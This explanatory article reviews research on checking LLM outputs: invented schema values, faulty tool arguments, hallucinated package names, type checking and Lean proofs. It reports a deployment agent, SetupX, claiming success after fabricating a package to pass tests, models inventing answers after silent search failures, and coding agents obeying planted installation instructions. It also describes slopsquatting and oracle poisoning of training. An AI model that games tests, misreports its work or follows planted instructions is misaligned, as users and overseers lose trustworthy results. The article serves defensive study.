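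Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about support calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 forms, because that field was a closed list of moods. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field took free text and the model could write "no quote available". When given the transcript, all four models in this test filled in every field correctly, so the refusals and disclaimers were not just general caution.

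A written instruction may not override the schema. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer people's reactions cut invented reactions in prose from 39% to 4%. But when the schema had required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Adding an "unknown" value works better for models that use it, but many do not. Usman also enforced a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence", and five open models still invented a reaction in every trial.

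A minimum list length works like a required field. Barali and Paudel compared the same documents with and without one, using documents that contained fewer items than the schema's minimum of three or five. The table shows how often the eight open models listed more items than the document contained:

| Condition | Lists that were too long |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% |
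| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

The enforced figure is nearly inevitable because the engine prevents the model from stopping early. The 55.4% is more informative because the models were free to write a shorter list. Adding a sentence saying that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum. Sending short lists back with the validation error made the problem worse. Among the lists returned to Qwen3.5-9B, the share with surplus items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

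Even requiring a list to have at least one item causes errors when the document contains no such items. For these documents, models listed at least one item 34.9% of the time with no minimum and 82.4% of the time when the engine enforced a minimum of one. Allowing "N/A" reduced this to 30.0%. Usman's open models did much worse, perhaps because here the prompt stated when to use "N/A". According to Barali and Paudel, 7.7% of the schemas in the collection by Geng and colleagues set such a minimum on a list of text entries or objects.

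Closed lists raise the same problem when none of the options fits. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, each with a list of primary-care codes from a search engine. They told the models to choose one code, or to return an empty answer if none was good enough. Most models almost never invented a code, but they also rarely left the answer empty, and in one case a model chose a code for an unintelligible expression. Of the wrong choices the researchers analysed, 49% came from lists that contained a suitable code. An empty answer would have been correct for the rest, because the expression was too vague for any code (35%) or the right code existed but was not on the list (16%).

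The best model scored 0.874 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while always taking the search engine's first result scored 0.804. The closed list almost eliminated invalid codes, but the models were only modestly better than this simple rule at choosing among valid ones.

### Valid but wrong arguments in tool calls

The same errors occur when a model fills in the record of arguments for a tool call, such as a call to a search service. *Agent Seer* (2026) scored the arguments of tool calls and sorted 360 faulty records by their worst fault. That fault was a wrong value in 223 records, irrelevant arguments in 44, and a problem with format, type, completeness or name in the other 93. A schema check could therefore have caught about a quarter at most. *BioTool* (2026) gives an example from BLAST, a program that searches for similar biological sequences. A model chose "blastp",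 which compares a protein with other proteins, when the task needed "tblastn", which compares it with translated DNA or RNA. Both values are valid, so the program runs and returns results for a different question.

Services can hide such errors by accepting values they do not support. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service where the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none, with no error message. Writing a company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" made the service ignore the filter and return 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

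The researchers sent 219 deliberately altered values to services from 27 companies. When the published schema contained a rule that a program could check, all 111 bad values produced an error. When only the written description contained the rule, 44 of 61 failed silently. The first result is nearly true by definition, because a schema validator in front of the services produced 110 of the 111 errors. Monid, the company that runs this validator, is affiliated with the researchers. The second result is more relevant to practice, because only 15.2% of parameters in 2,501 public service descriptions had any constraint that a program could check.

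Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. One service accepted eighteen department names, but its description gave only one example, "executive". The models chose an unaccepted name in 88 of 88 attempts. After the researchers put the accepted names into the schema as an enum, this fell to 0 of 89. Models also did well when the description listed all the values in prose, but then no validator could catch their few mistakes.

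Few models detected that a search had failed this way. In the 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the model told the user that no such people existed in 41% and gave an invented number in 12%. Models tried another value in only 11 of the conversations, and none of those attempts succeeded. Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, likewise found that 54% of wrong answers came with no rejected call, refusal or retry that a program could have detected, though Huang had deliberately worsened the tool descriptions.

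An incomplete list can produce a wrong value that looks even more normal. The schema for a car-search service described the vehicle's condition as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got a page of real cars of the wrong kind. Adding the missing option to the schema solved the problem. Without it, a program could detect the error only by comparing the call with the user's request.

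## Checking package names against registries

Unlike the car-search schema, which left out an option, a package registry can list every package it holds, so a program can look up any package name a model generates. The lookup takes one request, but extracting the names from the text and interpreting a match are harder.

### From an install command to a verdict

Suppose a model answers a programming question with this command:

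```
pip install "VectorCache[redis]>=2.0" pandas
```

A checking program could handle it in five steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find an install command in a code block | The line above |
| Remove the command, version limits and optional extras | `VectorCache`, `pandas` |
| Put the names in the registry's standard form | `vectorcache`, `pandas` |
| Request each name's record from PyPI | 404 (not found), 200 (found) |
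| Give a verdict | `vectorcache` does not exist, `pandas` does |

The third step is necessary because PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent. The command is only an illustration, but the package name comes from *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), which reports that two Llama models invented it and that PyPI had no such package.

Raj and Sahu built a tool that checks the package names in a small model's code and prompts the model again if it flags one. Their first version searched the whole response, so it treated "github" and "python" in ordinary sentences as package names, along with the abbreviation `np` in `import numpy as np`. When a tester typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the tool reported "and" as an invented package. This version flagged a name in every attempt for 79% of prompts. Limiting the search to code lowered this to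 57%, and adding a software fix and a table of packages whose import names differ from their package names lowered it to 30%. The prompts varied somewhat between versions, but more than half of the original failures seem to have come from errors in the tool.

Extraction errors can also go unnoticed. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, describes a script that extracted "installation", "both" and "binaries" from a coding agent's prose as package names. All three were registered, so the lookup accepted them.

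### Invented names in five models of 2026

The most careful recent measurement is the fourth version of Churilov's study, from November 2026. In April, Churilov gave five models the 39,969 prompts from the 2024 study by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, and five answers were missing, which left 199,840. The models answered without looking anything up, so the results don't describe coding agents that can search a registry.

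| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals or no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
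| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. All five models, including DeepSeek, the only open one, have rates close to those of the commercial models of 2024. The true rates could be higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

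All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). A short list of known bad names would have caught a large share of the errors on these prompts. Such a list would have been much less likely to do so with the models of 2024.

Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package: adding, removing or changing one character gives a real name. This doesn't prove that they are misspellings, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so many plausible strings are one edit away from a real name. Churilov earlier used a limit of two edits but dropped it because 81 of the 104 names fell within it.

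### How the study's own validator went wrong

The first three versions of the study reported higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. They used package lists from 2025 and treated the names in import lines as package names. Adding up Churilov's corrections for the five models gives these totals:

| Reason for removing a mention from the count | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 |
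| Name that the registry would not accept, such as one with a space | 305 |
| Package that already existed when the model answered | 299 |
| Unclear | 75 |
| Other | 7 |
| Total | 1,592 of 7,955 |

By the new standard, the old validator had a precision of about 80%. The largest group of false positives was correct code, such as `import cv2` for the package opencv-python. Churilov now accepts a name if it appears only in import lines and a public table of about 1,157 import names links it to a real package. If a model writes `pip install cv2` even once, the name stays flagged, because pip would fetch whatever someone had registered as cv2.

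This correction covers only Python. The 104 shared names still include four real Ember modules, such as @ember/service, which together account for 148 mentions. Some of these mentions are probably correct code too.

Outdated lists caused the 299 errors about existing packages, so the fourth version queries the live registries instead. The program looks up each name by two methods and repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later. It checks PyPI names through two of PyPI's own interfaces, and npm names through the npm registry and deps.dev, a separate package index. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups return 404. If the methods disagree, or a request times out or hits a server error, the program marks the name "unknown". Without this third verdict, it might treat a timeout as a missing package and report a real name as invented.

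A live lookup can miss a hallucinated name, because someone may have registered it after the model invented it. Churilov therefore compares each package's creation date with the time of the answer. Of the 2,464 names that reached this stage, 2,257 were absent, 25 belonged to packages created after the answer, 161 belonged to packages created before it, and 21 were unknown. No request failed in either round, so the unknown verdicts had other causes, such as removed packages with no recorded creation date. A tool that approves installations needs only the current state of the registry, but it should block an unknown name until a later lookup succeeds.

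### Slopsquatting

A successful lookup proves only that someone has registered the name. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package under a name that models invent, so that users who trust the model install it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat*, the term comes from Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

An attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names of nonexistent packages from their answers, and publishes malicious code under some of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this because neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Churilov's 199,840 model answers cost about $1,160, and an attacker could succeed with far fewer.

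While the name `vectorcache` is unregistered, `pip install vectorcache` fails and does no harm. Once an attacker registers it, the same command installs the attacker's code. The registry's response also changes from 404 to 200, so an existence check stops flagging the name once it becomes dangerous.

Existence checks can approve the wrong package even without an attacker. Schipper looked up `tabula`, a name models give for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package of that name, last updated in 2012, but it formats text tables. The PDF tool is called tabula-py.

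### How often invented names get registered

On 30 April 2026, Churilov mistakenly published the list of invented names shared by all five models, and it stayed online until 7 November. This allowed published and unpublished names to be compared. Over about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered: 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group.

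Names that all five models invent might attract more registrations even without publication, so the main test compared them with names that exactly four models invent, matched by frequency and length. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +2.5, so there is no detectable effect of publication.

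The experiment is small, though, and could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. The exposed archive had only 20 downloads, and perhaps no attacker saw it. A widely read list might have a different effect. Attackers also don't need the list, because they can query the models themselves.

Of the 25 registered packages, one contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and ordinary developers also register plausible names, so the 25 registrations are not a count of attacks.

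At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Either attackers had chosen names that models tend to invent, or attackers and models both tend to produce names that sound plausible. For 13 of these names, npm had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder, so a lookup still finds a package.

### Reported attacks up to December 2026

To confirm a slopsquatting attack, an investigator needs evidence that a model invented a package name, that an attacker then registered it for that reason, and that a victim installed the package. None of the cases below has evidence for all three. The closest may be the malicious npm package in Churilov's study, since the models produced its name before anyone registered it. But the attacker may have chosen the name independently, and Churilov reports no victims.

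News reports linked a much larger campaign to hallucinations. An attacker published hundreds of malicious npm packages within 48 hours, which *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) dates to between 4 and 6 August 2026. The original analysis, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, counts 788 packages. Despite its title, it says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it gives no evidence that any model suggests them. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspected link to an April campaign that used dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one. This technique would explain the names without any hallucination.

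Blocking installation scripts is not enough. The malware in these packages ran when a program imported them, so npm's restrictions on automatic install scripts did not stop it.

Two other reports describe incidents with no established victim. In a second-hand account on a company blog, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) recounts how an engineer at the software firm Softjourn nearly installed a malicious package that a coding agent had recommended. The engineer stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. In January 2026, as an experiment, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a package name that agents kept inventing. According to 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, 237 code repositories downloaded it within weeks, but the article does not explain how they were counted.

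Attackers can also target models without relying on hallucinations. 張 describes a campaign in which a group linked to North Korea published working packages with documentation written to make models recommend them. The malware was in those packages' dependencies. In *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, Kovacs (2026) reported in July that researchers had demonstrated a related attack called HalluSquatting, which relies on invented names of code repositories rather than packages.

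### Checks beyond existence

A stricter check also considers a package's age, its reputation or whether someone has approved it. Each rule treats the same packages differently:

| Check | Invented name, still free | Malicious package, one week old | `tabula`, when the user needs tabula-py | Genuine package, one week old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
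| Minimum age of 30 days | Rejects | Rejects for three more weeks | Accepts | Rejects for three more weeks |
| Reputation | Rejects | Rejects unless the attacker fakes the signals | May reject | Often rejects |
| Approved list | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects unless someone approved it | Rejects until someone approves it |

An age limit gives security companies time to find and report malware, but a patient attacker can wait until the package is old enough to pass. Raj and Sahu's tool checks reputation with a statistical classifier that uses ten features. Two of them, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub, provide 82% of the signal. A simple rule based on those two did just as well, with an average F1 of 0.99 against 0.98, though the tests had only 2 to 12 invented names per model. PyPI's public interface usually doesn't show the maintainers, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub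 link, which Raj and Sahu did not test. They report that the classifier can wrongly flag new packages for months.

Raj and Sahu conclude that half of the invented names their tool flagged were already on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. That share is probably too high. Of the 90 flags on registered names, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, all correct import names of well-known packages. `import faiss` is correct, but `pip install faiss` fetches the wrong package. The tool collects names from both kinds of line and the results don't separate them, so many of these flags may be false alarms. The table of import names can't prevent these false alarms because the tool consults it only after the registry returns a 404. They chose that order so that an attacker who registers a name like `cv2` can't use the table to avoid the reputation check.

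Instead of judging packages' reputations automatically, a company can let its developers install only packages on an approved list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enforces a list through constrained decoding, which it switches on only when a model starts writing an install command. Compiling the list in advance makes it practical to include all of PyPI's more than 700,000 packages. In tests, five models invented no package names in install commands, and each answer took only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer.

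The zero follows from the mask and doesn't show that the models chose the right packages. In one of the paper's examples, a model suggests the nonexistent `google-protobuf` when the user needs `protobuf`. Masking could turn this into the name of an unrelated Google package, as it turned `matrix_rank` into `matrix_power` in the PyTorch example. A list of everything on PyPI also includes any malicious packages. An older copy would omit recently added ones, so the outdated lists that caused false alarms in Churilov's study would have given some protection against slopsquatting.

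By refusing certain names, registries can protect even users who run no checks. Churilov sent PyPI the names that all five models invented (109, according to Schipper). PyPI replied that its prohibited names and its rules on equivalent spellings blocked all but 41. For npm, the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of 18 names. These figures refer to the uncorrected list, and Churilov has no newer estimate. Registries can block in advance only the names that someone has predicted.

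### Lookups by coding agents

A coding agent can query the registry itself, which should prevent most attempts to install a name that nobody has registered. Schipper collected 34 package names from a month of agents' install commands, a tiny sample from one developer. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it was Schipper's own unpublished package, so the alarm was false.

Installing a package to check that it exists is unsafe, because a Python package can run code during installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents follow installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning names, sources or versions. The same models recognised the attacks when asked about them. A short security prompt, together with a program that verifies the name, source and version before installation, closed most of the gap between recognising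 the attacks and avoiding them.

An agent may also fabricate a package when the real one is unavailable. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up software but lacked the credentials to download one of its packages. They could make the tests pass only by writing a substitute for the package or changing the tests. One system, SetupX, reported success after the tests passed with a fabricated package. A registry lookup would not catch this, since the agent installs nothing from the registry.

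### Training with the registry as a signal

Developers can also use the registry to train a model to invent fewer names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call their method adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming prompts, and a program looks up each package in a copy of PyPI's list and labels it as valid or invented. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}} + 1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

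The first term rewards the model for giving valid package names a high probability. The last does the same for all the surrounding text, to preserve the model's general ability. For an invented name, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p}{p_0}\right)$$

where *p* is the name's current probability, *p*₀ is its probability in the original model, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, when *p* equals *p*₀, and approaches zero as *p* falls. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewrites it in different words and training continues on the new version.

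| Model | Invented names before | After | Average coding score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The researchers trained the model on only 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented package names, and tested it on 40 reworded versions of the same tasks. The results show that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks. Unlike checking each answer, this method needs no registry access when people use the model.

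Like any existence check, the training signal can accept a poor recommendation if the package name is registered. In one example, training made a model recommend `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` instead of the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. The training rewarded `wsgiref` because the name is on PyPI, even though the module comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

An attacker could exploit this by registering invented names before training starts. The program would label them as valid, and training would make the model recommend them more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and note that nothing in the process would reveal it, so they recommend using a copy of the registry audited for such packages. Churilov's results suggest that few names would be affected, since only about 1% of invented names gained an owner in six months, but at least one of the packages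 registered under those names contained malware.

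## Checking generated code and proofs

Even when every package a program imports is real, the code can call functions that those packages don't contain. A registry lists packages but not their functions, so a validator has to compare each call with the package's definitions. Static analysis tools can do this without running the code.

### How a type checker finds an invented argument

A type checker is a static analysis tool that finds places where code uses a value or function in a way its definition doesn't allow. One example is the stem-plot call from the tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues:

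```python
plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)
```

The checker first uses the program's import lines to establish that `plt` stands for `matplotlib.pyplot`. It then finds the definition of `stem`, either in the library's code or in a type stub, a file that lists a library's functions with their arguments and types. In recent versions of Matplotlib the definition is roughly:

```python
def stem(*args, linefmt=None, markerfmt=None, basefmt=None,
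         bottom=0, label=None, orientation="vertical", data=None)
```

The first item, `*args`, accepts unnamed values such as `x` and `y`. A named argument must match one of the seven names that follow. `use_line_collection` matches none of them, so the checker reports an error.

A checker's verdict depends on which version of the library definitions it uses, just as the result of a package lookup depends on the date of the package list. Older versions of Matplotlib accepted `use_line_collection`, so a checker with old stubs would not flag the call. Another of the study's examples, `tf.Session()`, was correct in TensorFlow 1 but fails in TensorFlow 2. The models may have learned both from code that worked when it was written.

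Python hides other errors because the type of a value can depend on what happens when the program runs. In pandas, a library for data tables, selecting one column gives a Series and selecting several gives a DataFrame. Take this line:

```python
result = table[columns].merge(other)
```

In pandas, a DataFrame has a `merge` method but a Series does not. If a program reads `columns` from a settings file, a type checker can't determine which of the two `df[columns]` will be. It can accept a call to `merge` on the result and perhaps miss an error, or flag the call and perhaps reject working code.

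Type stubs also leave out information needed to catch some errors. The call `np.random.choice(a=[(3,3),(3,4)], ...)` fails because the function requires a one-dimensional list and this one contains pairs. The stubs don't specify the number of dimensions, so type checkers accept the call.

### How much static analysis catches

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and their own grammar based on library documentation. For comparison, they asked the model o3-mini to judge whether each program would run. Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models generated the programs for Python tasks that require libraries. The tasks came from the benchmarks DS-1000 (7 data-science libraries), ODEX (79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (139 libraries).

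They counted a program as containing an invented feature if it stopped with one of four Python errors: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a type error. This definition is broader than the one used so far for hallucination, since adding a number to text also causes a type error, even though nothing in the code is invented.

The paper's abstract gives the earlier range, 8.1% to 40%, as a share of responses, but the detailed results suggest that it is a share of errors. On DS-1000, 8.1% of GPT-4's errors involved an invented feature, which is about 2% of its responses. For the three small models, between 5.4% and 22.2% of responses involved one.

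The type checkers detected between 14% and 85% of the invented features, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the results for GPT-4's code, counting errors of every kind:

| Tool | DS-1000: detection rate | DS-1000: precision | ODEX: detection rate | ODEX: precision | BigCodeBench: detection rate | BigCodeBench: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 62% | 50% | 82% | 43% | 20% | 34% |
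| Mypy | 23% | 16% | 81% | 43% | 9% | 24% |
| Grammar | 15% | 53% | 11% | 52% | 6% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 55% | 32% | 79% | 11% | 57% |

The 82% detection rate on ODEX is much less useful than it looks. About 43% of GPT-4's ODEX programs failed to run, so a tool that flagged programs at random would have had about the same precision as Pyright. The researchers link the high rate to functions that return nothing, which the type checkers flag easily.

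The grammar missed most errors because it recognises a library call only if the call starts with the library's name or usual abbreviation. One program had imported `CountVectorizer` by name, so the grammar missed the invented argument `punctuation_pattern` in a call to it. The grammar also flagged `tf.int32`, which is real, because the documentation did not mention it.

To find out how much better such tools could become, the researchers examined 600 programs with invented features by hand, 200 from each benchmark. They recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged each one, whether the reason was right, and whether any static method could plausibly have found the error:

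| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Possible in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

A flag with the wrong reason still stops a faulty program, but the person or model repairing the program may look at the wrong line. The last column is a matter of judgement, although two annotators labelled a third of the cases and mostly agreed. The largest group of causes involved how data and control pass through a program, ranging from 34% of cases on BigCodeBench to 57% on DS-1000. Better tracking of types could catch many of these.

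Static analysis can't find errors that depend on the data. If a program averages a column that contains both numbers and text, the problem isn't visible in the code. Static analysis also can't resolve an unclear request. Some BigCodeBench tasks mention a "Dataset", and models wrote code that handles a DataFrame, but the tests supplied a NumPy array. Other failures came from mistakes in the tests.

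Unclear requests caused about 37% of the apparent hallucinations on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench, but only 1% on DS-1000, which has the longest prompts. Many of those on ODEX and BigCodeBench are therefore arguably not model errors. For clearly specified tasks, the upper limit on what static analysis could catch is probably closer to the 77% for DS-1000.

### Repairing and preventing invented features

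Miranda-Pena and colleagues next gave o3-mini the 5,502 programs that had failed to run and asked it to fix them. The table shows what this did to GPT-4's results when o3-mini had no help from a type checker:

| Benchmark | Failed to run | Ran but failed the tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 23.2% → 14.7% | 29.1% → 36.0% | 47.7% → 49.3% |
| ODEX | 43.0% → 32.5% | 21.8% → 24.3% | 35.2% → 43.2% |
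| BigCodeBench | 20.4% → 17.4% | 33.6% → 35.4% | 46.0% → 47.2% |

Repair helped on ODEX, but on DS-1000 most of the programs it stopped from crashing gave wrong results. Adding Pyright's report did not improve on o3-mini alone on DS-1000, with 48.7% correct.

The researchers conclude that invented features are hard to repair. On BigCodeBench, these features made up 36.6% of GPT-4's errors before repair and 35.4% of those that remained afterwards. On ODEX, the share for Gemma 2 2B rose from 23.8% to 51.0%. But on DS-1000 the share fell for every model, and GPT-4's fell from 8.1% to 1.9%. The share of remaining errors is also an imperfect measure of how hard invented features are to repair, because it rises whenever other errors are easier to fix.

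Constrained decoding should work better in theory. With the grammar enforced, the three small models had these results, as percentages of all responses:

| Model | DS-1000: invented | DS-1000: correct | ODEX: invented | ODEX: correct | BigCodeBench: invented | BigCodeBench: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.4 → 12.6 | 5.9 → 6.3 | 5.4 → 4.8 | 23.5 → 20.8 | 22.2 → 18.1 | 10.0 → 11.5 |
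| Granite 3B | 10.4 → 6.7 | 8.9 → 6.5 | 8.9 → 8.2 | 18.0 → 18.6 | 18.4 → 21.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7 → 6.6 | 34.2 → 29.9 | 6.0 → 4.4 | 33.2 → 28.3 | 7.6 → 8.2 | 40.9 → 38.5 |

Invented features became rarer in six of the nine combinations, but so did correct programs. The grammar's gaps probably explain both results. It can't block invented methods in calls it doesn't recognise, and it blocks real functions that the library's documentation omits. Responses also took about 35 seconds instead of 22.

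### Enforcing types during generation

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with declared types, which its compiler checks before the program runs, so a constraint on generated code can use more information than it can in Python. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from six open models were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. An ordinary grammar of the language prevents only the syntax errors, because it doesn't record which variables exist or what types they have.

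Their software adds that record to constrained decoding. In one of their examples, CodeLlama 34B is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`. This is correct syntax, but `parseInt` requires a string and `num` is a number. The constraint software has recorded the type of `num` from the second line and takes the required type from the definition of `parseInt`. It then searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into a string. Calling `num.toString()` does this, so the software permits `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`. A standard type checker could not do this while the code is being generated because it checks only complete programs.

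The search is too slow to run for every token in the vocabulary. When the researchers tried that, generation exceeded a five-minute limit on every problem. Their software instead checks only the token the model picks, and has the model pick another if the check fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first choice passed 99.4% of the time. Generation took on average 39% longer on the HumanEval benchmark and 52% longer on MBPP.

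When models wrote programs from a description, the type constraints cut compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect syntax constraints would have cut them by 9.0% and 4.8%. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5%, because most programs already compiled without the constraints. On HumanEval, only 15 of Gemma 2 27B's 636 programs failed to compile. The constraints reduced this to 2, and the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. The number of correct programs rose by 5.0% when models translated code from Python and by 37.0% when they repaired code that had not compiled.

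These results look better than those of the Python grammar, but Miranda-Pena and colleagues applied their constraints to every response. Because the software covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the others. Their constraints therefore could not break a program that was already correct.

The constraints can also make a model produce text it would not normally write. When they blocked CodeLlama from using a nonexistent `.sort` method, it generated `.toString` instead and then kept adding string operations without finishing the line.

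### What running the code reveals

A developer can also find invented functions by running the program. The software developer Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that this makes them the least harmful kind of hallucination. Unlike a false statement in prose, an invented method causes an error message as soon as the code runs, and the developer or a coding agent can then fix it. Willison considers the real risk to be mistakes in code that no compiler or interpreter catches.

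GPT-4's results support this ranking. On DS-1000 and BigCodeBench, more of its programs ran but failed the tests than crashed. Some of those programs were correct but failed because the tests accept only certain solutions. For instance, a test that reads a chart's title one way can reject a program that correctly set the title another way. Even so, crashes were the smaller problem, and they were easier to notice.

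Running a program exposes an invented function only if the program reaches the line that calls it. If a shop's software calls an invented function only when a refund fails, the software may work for months before it crashes. A type checker reads every line, including the ones that rarely run.

Some invented names cause no error. In JavaScript, reading a property that an object doesn't have gives `undefined`, and the program continues. Some Python functions accept arguments of any name and ignore those they don't use. If a model invents a `max_price` argument for a search function of this kind, the search could run with no price limit and no warning.

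Running generated code to check it can itself cause damage, as with a slopsquatted package. Other generated code may delete files or send data to the wrong place by mistake. Developers can limit the harm by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to anything valuable, but they have to do this before they know whether the code is safe.

### Proofs checked by Lean

Tests check code only on the inputs someone tries, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The component of Lean that checks proofs, called the kernel, is designed to reject any proof with an invalid step, however convincing the argument sounds.

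Formal proofs used to require a lot of human work. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

A successful run of Lean can still be misleading if someone doesn't check what the proof assumes. Lean allows the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and it allows authors to add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, describes four levels of checking, each of which finds more problems:

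| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds invalid or missing steps in the theorem itself |
| A list of the axioms used | Finds missing proofs in earlier results and any extra assumptions |
| lean4checker, which rechecks the stored proofs | Finds theorems that code has added without the kernel's approval |
| comparator, which compares the result with a separate, trusted statement | Finds code that changes the meaning of the theorem |

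The manual recommends the last check for high-risk cases and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Lean proofs can run arbitrary code during checking, so comparator builds them in a sandbox.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it although it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, because of a different bug that its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

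The computer scientist Paulson (2026) doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that second checkers are worthwhile, since he knows of no case where one caught an error the main kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would presumably have rejected the proof, so the case is a better argument for updating the second checker than for dropping it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean has come with four additional kernels since October. Claude models wrote one of them and, under close human supervision, proved that it is consistent.

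### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

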